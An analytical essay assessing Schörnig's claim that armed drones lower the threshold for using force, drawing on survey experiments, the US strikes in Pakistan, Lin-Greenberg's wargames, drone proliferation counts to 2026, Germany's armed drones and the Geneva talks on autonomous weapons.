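The political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested the central claim of *Robot Warriors* on members of the American public. They reported their survey experiments in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015) and in a book, *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018). In experiments of this kind, participants read about a military operation and say whether they support it. Researchers randomly assign each participant one version, for instance one with drones or one with ground troops. Since the groups are otherwise alike, any difference in support should come from the weapon.

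Participants in Walsh and Schulzke's research supported drone strikes more readily than sending ground troops, as Schörnig would have predicted. But Walsh and Schulzke described the effects of drones as nuanced, and their work does not support the simplest fear, that people will approve of any war if no soldier is at risk.

Comparing drones with ground troops also makes the theory look stronger than it is. A government that wants to hit a camp in a country with weak air defences can usually send a jet, and the pilot will very probably return. If voters like drones only because they keep soldiers off the ground, drones continue a change that air power had already brought about. Answering a questionnaire also differs from ordering an attack, because governments know things about a mission that voters do not and have to face the consequences.

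Mützenich and Bieger questioned whether killing from a distance is so easy, citing studies in which drone pilots had symptoms of stress much like those of soldiers in the field. This is a good reply to Oudes and Zwijnenburg's worry that drone pilots treat war as a video game, but it does not affect Schörnig's argument, which is about the government that sends the drone.

### The strikes in Pakistan

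The American campaign in Pakistan is the best real case from these years. The United States carried out more than 430 drone strikes there from 2004 onwards, although the two countries were not at war. It hardly ever sent soldiers across the border, with the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as the main exception, so it was evidently willing to use drones where it would not send troops. The comparison with jets is again harder, but Pakistan's government would have found regular bombing by American pilots much more difficult to tolerate, and a captured pilot would have caused a crisis for both countries. Drones probably lowered the threshold for using force here, both because they spared American lives and because they carried less political risk.

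Nobody knows how many civilians American drone strikes killed in Pakistan. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British group of reporters, estimated between 424 and 969. New America, a think tank in Washington, counted between 245 and 303, partly because it listed some victims as unknown rather than as militants or civilians. The American government admitted to far fewer, between 64 and 116 civilian deaths in 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015, even though its total also covered Yemen, Somalia and Libya. Few outsiders could reach the tribal areas to check, and much of the press relied on anonymous officials who had reasons to describe the dead as militants.

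Oudes and Zwijnenburg cited a count of 16 American attacks, with between 204 and 321 victims, before one killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in 2009. They argued that each civilian death made the victim's relatives easier to recruit. David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, two former soldiers who had advised American commanders, made a similar case in the *New York Times* that year. Sauer and Schörnig relied on it when they warned that strikes could create a "siege mentality".

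Aqil Shah disputed the claim that drone strikes drive militant recruitment in *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018). He interviewed 147 people from North Waziristan, the district where most of the strikes took place, and used survey data on detained militants from elsewhere in Pakistan. He found little or no evidence that the strikes had much effect on recruitment. He found instead that people joined because of political and economic grievances or the Pakistani army's brutality, and some because militants forced them to. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi had reported in 2016 that drone strikes in Pakistan were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks.

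Shah's interviewees were not a random sample, and people whom the militants had terrorised may have judged the drones more favourably than others did. Still, his evidence is better than the anecdotes on the other side, and it counts against one part of the 2012 article. It does not refute the claim that drones are unpopular, since a person can hate the strikes without joining the Taliban. It also has no bearing on the claim about thresholds. If anything, a government will be more tempted to repeat a campaign that works and provokes little retaliation.

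### Were the fears exaggerated?

Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann made the broadest case against alarm in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016). They examined six situations in which drones might matter: counterterrorism, war between states, the outbreak of crises, coercive diplomacy, repression at home and terrorism by armed groups. They expected drones to help greatly in counterterrorism and in authoritarian governments' efforts to control their own people. They expected little effect on wars between states, because the drones of the time were slow and easy to shoot down.

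The writers agreed on this last point. Oudes and Zwijnenburg had written that drones would be inadequate against an enemy with good air defences, and Mützenich and Bieger did not expect armed forces to rely on drones alone in a conventional war. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann added that drones might calm some disputes, because two states that can watch a contested border all day have less reason to fear a surprise attack.

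Schörnig could accept much of this. He wrote mainly about wars of choice against weak opponents, such as counterterrorism campaigns, where his critics also thought drones mattered. They were also judging the drones of 2016, while he was worried about where arming robots and making them more autonomous would lead. But that answer again postpones any test of his warning, and in 2016 there was little evidence that the spread of drones had made relations between states more dangerous.

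An incident in February 2018 offered evidence both for and against Schörnig's warning. An Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and an Israeli helicopter shot it down. Israel then sent jets to bomb the vehicle that had controlled the drone, lost an F-16 to Syrian air defences, and responded with a much larger attack on Syrian and Iranian positions. A single drone had led to one of the most serious clashes on that front in decades, much as Schörnig had feared. But crewed aircraft did most of the fighting, Israel and Iran were already enemies, and the exchange was over within a day.

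## Drones in conflicts between states, 2019 to 2026

Clashes that began with one state's drone in another's airspace were still unusual in 2018, but by 2026 governments accused one another of drone attacks fairly often. In October 2026, Niger accused Chad of a drone attack, which Chad denied, and an Ethiopian drone struck Eritrean troops in Tigray. Drone Wars UK, a British campaign group, records both incidents in *States operating armed MALE drones*, a country-by-country list it updated in November 2026. MALE ("medium altitude, long endurance") drones are large, reusable aircraft such as the Reaper.

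### Counting the owners

Schörnig's figure of more than 45 states in 2010 was probably too low. Researchers at Bard College later put the number for that year at about 60, according to *Nearly 100 countries have military drones* (Pickrell, 2019), so some of the apparent growth since then comes from better counting. Their total for 2019 was 95, and *Drone Databook Update* (Gettinger, 2020) raised it to 102 in March 2020. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation* (2017) distinguished armed from unarmed drones, and Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) counts only large armed ones. The December 2025 version of *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a unit by Schörnig and Frank Sauer for an EU-funded online course, gives the total only as "more than 100" states.

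| Year | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | more than 45 | States that had drones or were developing them | Schörnig |
| 2010 | about 60 | States with military drones, counted in retrospect | Pickrell |
| 2017 | at least 90 | States with unarmed drones | CNAS |
| 2017 | more than 30 | States that had armed drones or were developing them | CNAS |
| 2020 | 102 | States with active military drone programmes | Gettinger |
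| 2025 | more than 100 | States that had ever developed or bought military drones | Schörnig and Sauer |
| 2025 | 48 | States operating large armed drones | Drone Wars UK |
| 2026 | 54 | States listed as operating large armed drones | Drone Wars UK |

The number of countries with drones of any kind has hardly changed since 2020, and it was never very informative. Of Gettinger's 102 countries, 90 had light drones and only 35 had heavy ones. The number of states with armed drones matters more for Schörnig's warning, and it has grown from a handful to about fifty. The 2026 list includes a few doubtful cases. Jordan has reportedly withdrawn its Chinese drones from service, contractors probably fly the ones in Libya, and Turkish forces may fly those in Somalia. However, the list also leaves out every country that has only one-way attack drones, which crash into their targets and explode.

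Schörnig and Sauer doubt that anyone can still keep an accurate count from public sources. The think tank New America stopped updating its survey in 2020, and outsiders don't know where the next shipment of drones will go.

### Where the drones came from

China sold the first wave of armed drones, and by the end of 2016 Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria, Egypt and Jordan all had them. Their quality was uneven. Jordan put its drones up for sale, and by 2019 crashes and poor maintenance had left Iraq with perhaps one that worked. Turkey then took over much of the market with the Bayraktar TB2, which its own army had received in 2016. Since the start of 2021, 24 countries have got their first armed drones from Turkey. Iran has supplied large drones to Russia and to forces in Ethiopia and Sudan, and has sent Russia a greater number of one-way attack drones.

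Schörnig and Sauer trace the rise of China and Turkey as drone producers partly to American export policy. Because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, the United States sold its best drones only to close allies such as Britain, so China was free to supply everyone else. Turkey wanted American drones and built its own industry after it could not get them.

This history partly supports the idea that Western investment caused the spread of armed drones. Other governments saw what these drones could do in the American campaigns after 2001, and Drone Wars UK describes African strikes on insurgents as an imitation of Western counterterrorism. Many analysts thought a drone Iran displayed in 2023 looked like a copy of the American Reaper. But Turkey became a competitor because the United States refused to sell it armed drones, which is evidence against the idea that export limits alone would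 slow the spread.

Many of the small one-way drones in Ukraine are converted consumer quadcopters. Western defence ministries did not create the market for flying cameras, and a promise from them in 2010 would probably not have prevented it. Much earlier, the American military had contributed indirectly by developing satellite navigation, one of the technologies that made precise drones possible.

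The list of buyers also counts against Schörnig's claim that drones tempt Western states in particular. Iraq carried out its first drone strike in December 2015, four years before France, and Italy's Reapers have carried weapons only since about 2023. Goxho (2026), in a policy brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute, argues that intervening "without the political cost of body bags" became the main Western way of fighting after Iraq and Afghanistan, and that it is now common practice rather than a Western advantage. Western governments evidently did want to avoid casualties among their own troops, but governments in Mali, Burkina Faso and Nigeria also wanted armed drones, though they fight insurgents on their own territory rather than wars of choice.

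### When the loss is a machine

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, agrees with Schörnig that governments will act more often when they have no pilot to lose, but he doubts that this leads to more wars. His theory of "remote-controlled restraint", set out in *Wargame of Drones* (2022), is that a government that loses a drone feels less anger and sees less need to weaken the attacker, so it responds more mildly and the crisis stays small.

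To test this, he randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams, each playing planners at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage falls on Katunian soil. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was an MC-12, a crewed plane, and that all four people on board had died.

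None of the drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance of this split. The discussions also differed. Players who had lost a drone made jokes ("Where do you bury the survivors?"), and one proposed sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off".

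The drone teams still wanted to respond. They worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft, and chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a higher state of alert or a show of force. One team threatened strikes if Katunia fired again and planned to escort future drones with fighter jets, which would expose pilots to the danger that drones were supposed to spare them. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if a state keeps losing drones, and sooner if its fleet is small.

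The wargame does not show whether the crew's deaths or the presence of a crew made the difference. Lin-Greenberg therefore surveyed 158 American officers and varied whether the pilot of the crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. The officers chose among five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a tougher response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot was rescued. This strengthens the wargame's finding, but everyone in both studies came from a military that can easily replace a Predator. A poorer state with only six Bayraktars might react much more strongly to losing one.

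Lin-Greenberg reports that players in another of his wargames were more likely to shoot down a drone when they expected no retaliation. His work therefore supports all three effects that CNAS asked about in 2017, but a few wargames cannot show whether those effects together raise or lower the risk of war.

Real incidents mostly fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

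The best-known case is Iran's destruction of an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth $130 million, on 20 June 2019. Relations were already very tense because President Trump had left the nuclear agreement with Iran. The World (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone. Trump himself gave the same reason, which is unusually direct evidence: "We had nobody in the drone." The United States responded with a cyberattack, but Trump also wrote that he had stopped airstrikes shortly before they were due to begin, because they would have been out of proportion to the loss of a drone.

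Russian drones and fighter jets both entered NATO airspace in 2025, and NATO responded to them differently. NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the drones, according to *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025), an article about Lin-Greenberg's book *The Remote Revolution*. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Neither kind of incursion led to war, perhaps because losing a drone matters little, or because Russia and NATO both dread war so much that they would have avoided it after almost any incident. But the drones made incursions frequent, and each one forced a government to decide whether to fire.

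In the book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning new steps between a protest and an attack. He also warns of moral hazard, because leaders who think drones are cheap and safe may start more confrontations. He calls his predictions probabilistic, so one badly chosen target could still set off a large war. On this evidence, Schörnig was right that drones lower the threshold for using force, but the lower threshold has so far been less dangerous than he feared, at least when only a machine is lost.

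### Lives saved or wars won

Schörnig thought the threshold for using force would fall because fewer of a country's own soldiers would die. Newer research gives more weight to other reasons. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers confronting each other over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of winning, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits. The dissertation describes each effect as marginal and not guaranteed.

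It also examined whether robotic weapons would make Russians more willing to support a hypothetical military intervention. The weapons had no significant effect, while moral arguments had the most influence. Schörnig's theory is hard to test in Russia because people there may be careful about what they tell a researcher about a war, and because his argument was about democracies. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, 2025) reports survey experiments in three democracies, Italy, Poland and Germany. Information about casualty aversion and the lower risk to soldiers did not significantly change support for drone strikes compared with traditional operations.

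Neither result proves that the effect is zero, and Americans in Walsh and Schulzke's earlier experiments preferred drones to ground troops. But if voters in Germany care so little about this advantage, casualty aversion is a weaker explanation for going to war than it seemed in 2010.

A better chance of winning may be the more dangerous temptation. Azerbaijan ordered Bayraktar drones from Turkey in June 2020 and used them that autumn, to considerable effect, in a war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. They arrived so quickly that Turkish contractors may have operated them. Lin-Greenberg mentions the political scientist Jason Lyall's argument that drones make frozen conflicts like this one easier to restart. Azerbaijan had many other reasons to fight and might have attacked without drones. Still, Lin-Greenberg's reassuring results concern crises in which one side loses a drone, and they provide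 little evidence about a government that buys drones because it has decided to win a war.

### Mass production

The RAND dissertation advises the United States to deter its rivals by improving its chances of winning and making mobilisation cheaper. Schörnig recommended almost the opposite. If rivals follow advice like RAND's, the result will be the arms race he warned about.

Ukraine has increased production fastest. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million small first-person-view drones a year, which pilots steer through an onboard camera. Purchases by countries at peace are better evidence of an arms race, because a country under invasion would build whatever weapons it could. The United States had ordered 30,000 drones and planned to buy 60,000 more,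 according to *Winning the Drone Age Is Now an Industrial Challenge*, an article from the market-research firm Visiongain. The head of the Pentagon unit responsible said adversaries were expanding their drone industries at an alarming rate. Britain has set aside £5 billion for military drones within a four-year defence budget of £298 billion, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*.

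*Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a 2025 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), finds that states are making and exporting these weapons at much higher rates than before. It also describes a parallel arms race in defences against them, including plans for "drone walls" along borders.

The West still makes large drones that other countries want. Belgium, Denmark, Canada and Poland have all ordered the Reaper's American successor. But when politicians urged Washington to give Reapers to Ukraine, American officials and Ukrainian pilots replied that Russian air defences would shoot them down. Ukraine's own Bayraktars had struck advancing Russian columns in the first months of the invasion but were rarely seen by August 2022. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann had predicted in 2016 that slow drones would do badly in wars between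 states. They were right about large aircraft but did not foresee millions of drones so cheap that losing them hardly matters.

The West has had to learn from others here. In 2025 the United States presented LUCAS, an inexpensive one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136. Large drones cost far more than small ones. Germany is paying €1.9 billion for eight large American drones, or nearly €240 million each, presumably including equipment and support. At the planned initial price of about $5,000 each, the 90,000 small drones in the American orders would cost some $450 million, less than a quarter of what Germany is paying.

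### Germany arms its drones, and Geneva agrees to write rules

In 2010 Schörnig feared that Germany would give up its role as an advocate of arms control for the sake of drones. In December 2020 the Social Democrats in parliament, led by Rolf Mützenich, blocked a plan to arm the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that Germany was leasing. The long parliamentary debate delayed the purchase, as defenders of German practice would have hoped. Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped to end the debate, and the government approved the weapons in 2022.

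The drones were first based in Israel, where German crews trained on them. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, Germany agreed to let Israeli forces use them for operations in Gaza. Supporters had promised that the drones would protect German soldiers, but they were available for another country's war before they were stationed in Germany. By early 2026, two had reportedly moved to the air base at Jagel in northern Germany, and the rest were due to follow by the middle of the year. The eight American drones, a maritime version called the SeaGuardian, are to arrive from 2028.

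The United States loosened the export rule that Schörnig had defended in 2017. Since 2020 it has treated drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as Category II under the MTCR, even if their range and payload would otherwise put them in the strictly controlled Category I. One stated aim was to "increase trade opportunities for US companies". The change was close to the exemption Horowitz had proposed, but the United States made it without a new agreement among the regime's members.

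Schörnig has also changed his explanation for why limits failed. In 2010 he urged the West to act while it still led. He and Sauer now write that restrictions were not possible in the 2000s, when few countries used drones and the technology was new, and that this is partly why drones succeeded. If they are right, limits could not be agreed when Western influence was greatest, and Schörnig's window of opportunity was much narrower than he had suggested. He no longer considers drones an "emerging technology".

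Most diplomatic effort has focused on autonomous weapons instead. Schörnig and Sauer mention that autonomy makes weapons faster, as Sparrow had pointed out, and lets them operate when an enemy jams the radio link that a remotely controlled drone needs. They fear "flash wars", in which machines respond to one another faster than people can intervene. They propose rules that depend on what the weapon attacks. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles can save lives, and navies have used such guns for decades. Many governments would prohibit machines that select people as targets, and allow attacks on military objects only within limits of time and place.

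States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than ten years. Schörnig and Sauer compare these talks with the ban on blinding lasers. States could give up those lasers with little military disadvantage, but many armed forces think autonomy will change warfare as gunpowder did. A looser approach has gained more support. By February 2025, 58 states had endorsed an American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which resembles the code of conduct Schörnig proposed in 2013.

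On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the rules, but the decision leaves open whether they will be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Schörnig had warned that the West would lose the power to start arms control once others caught up. Russia did resist binding rules, but so did the United States, the West's strongest military power, which had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and was not seeking a ban that its rivals could refuse.
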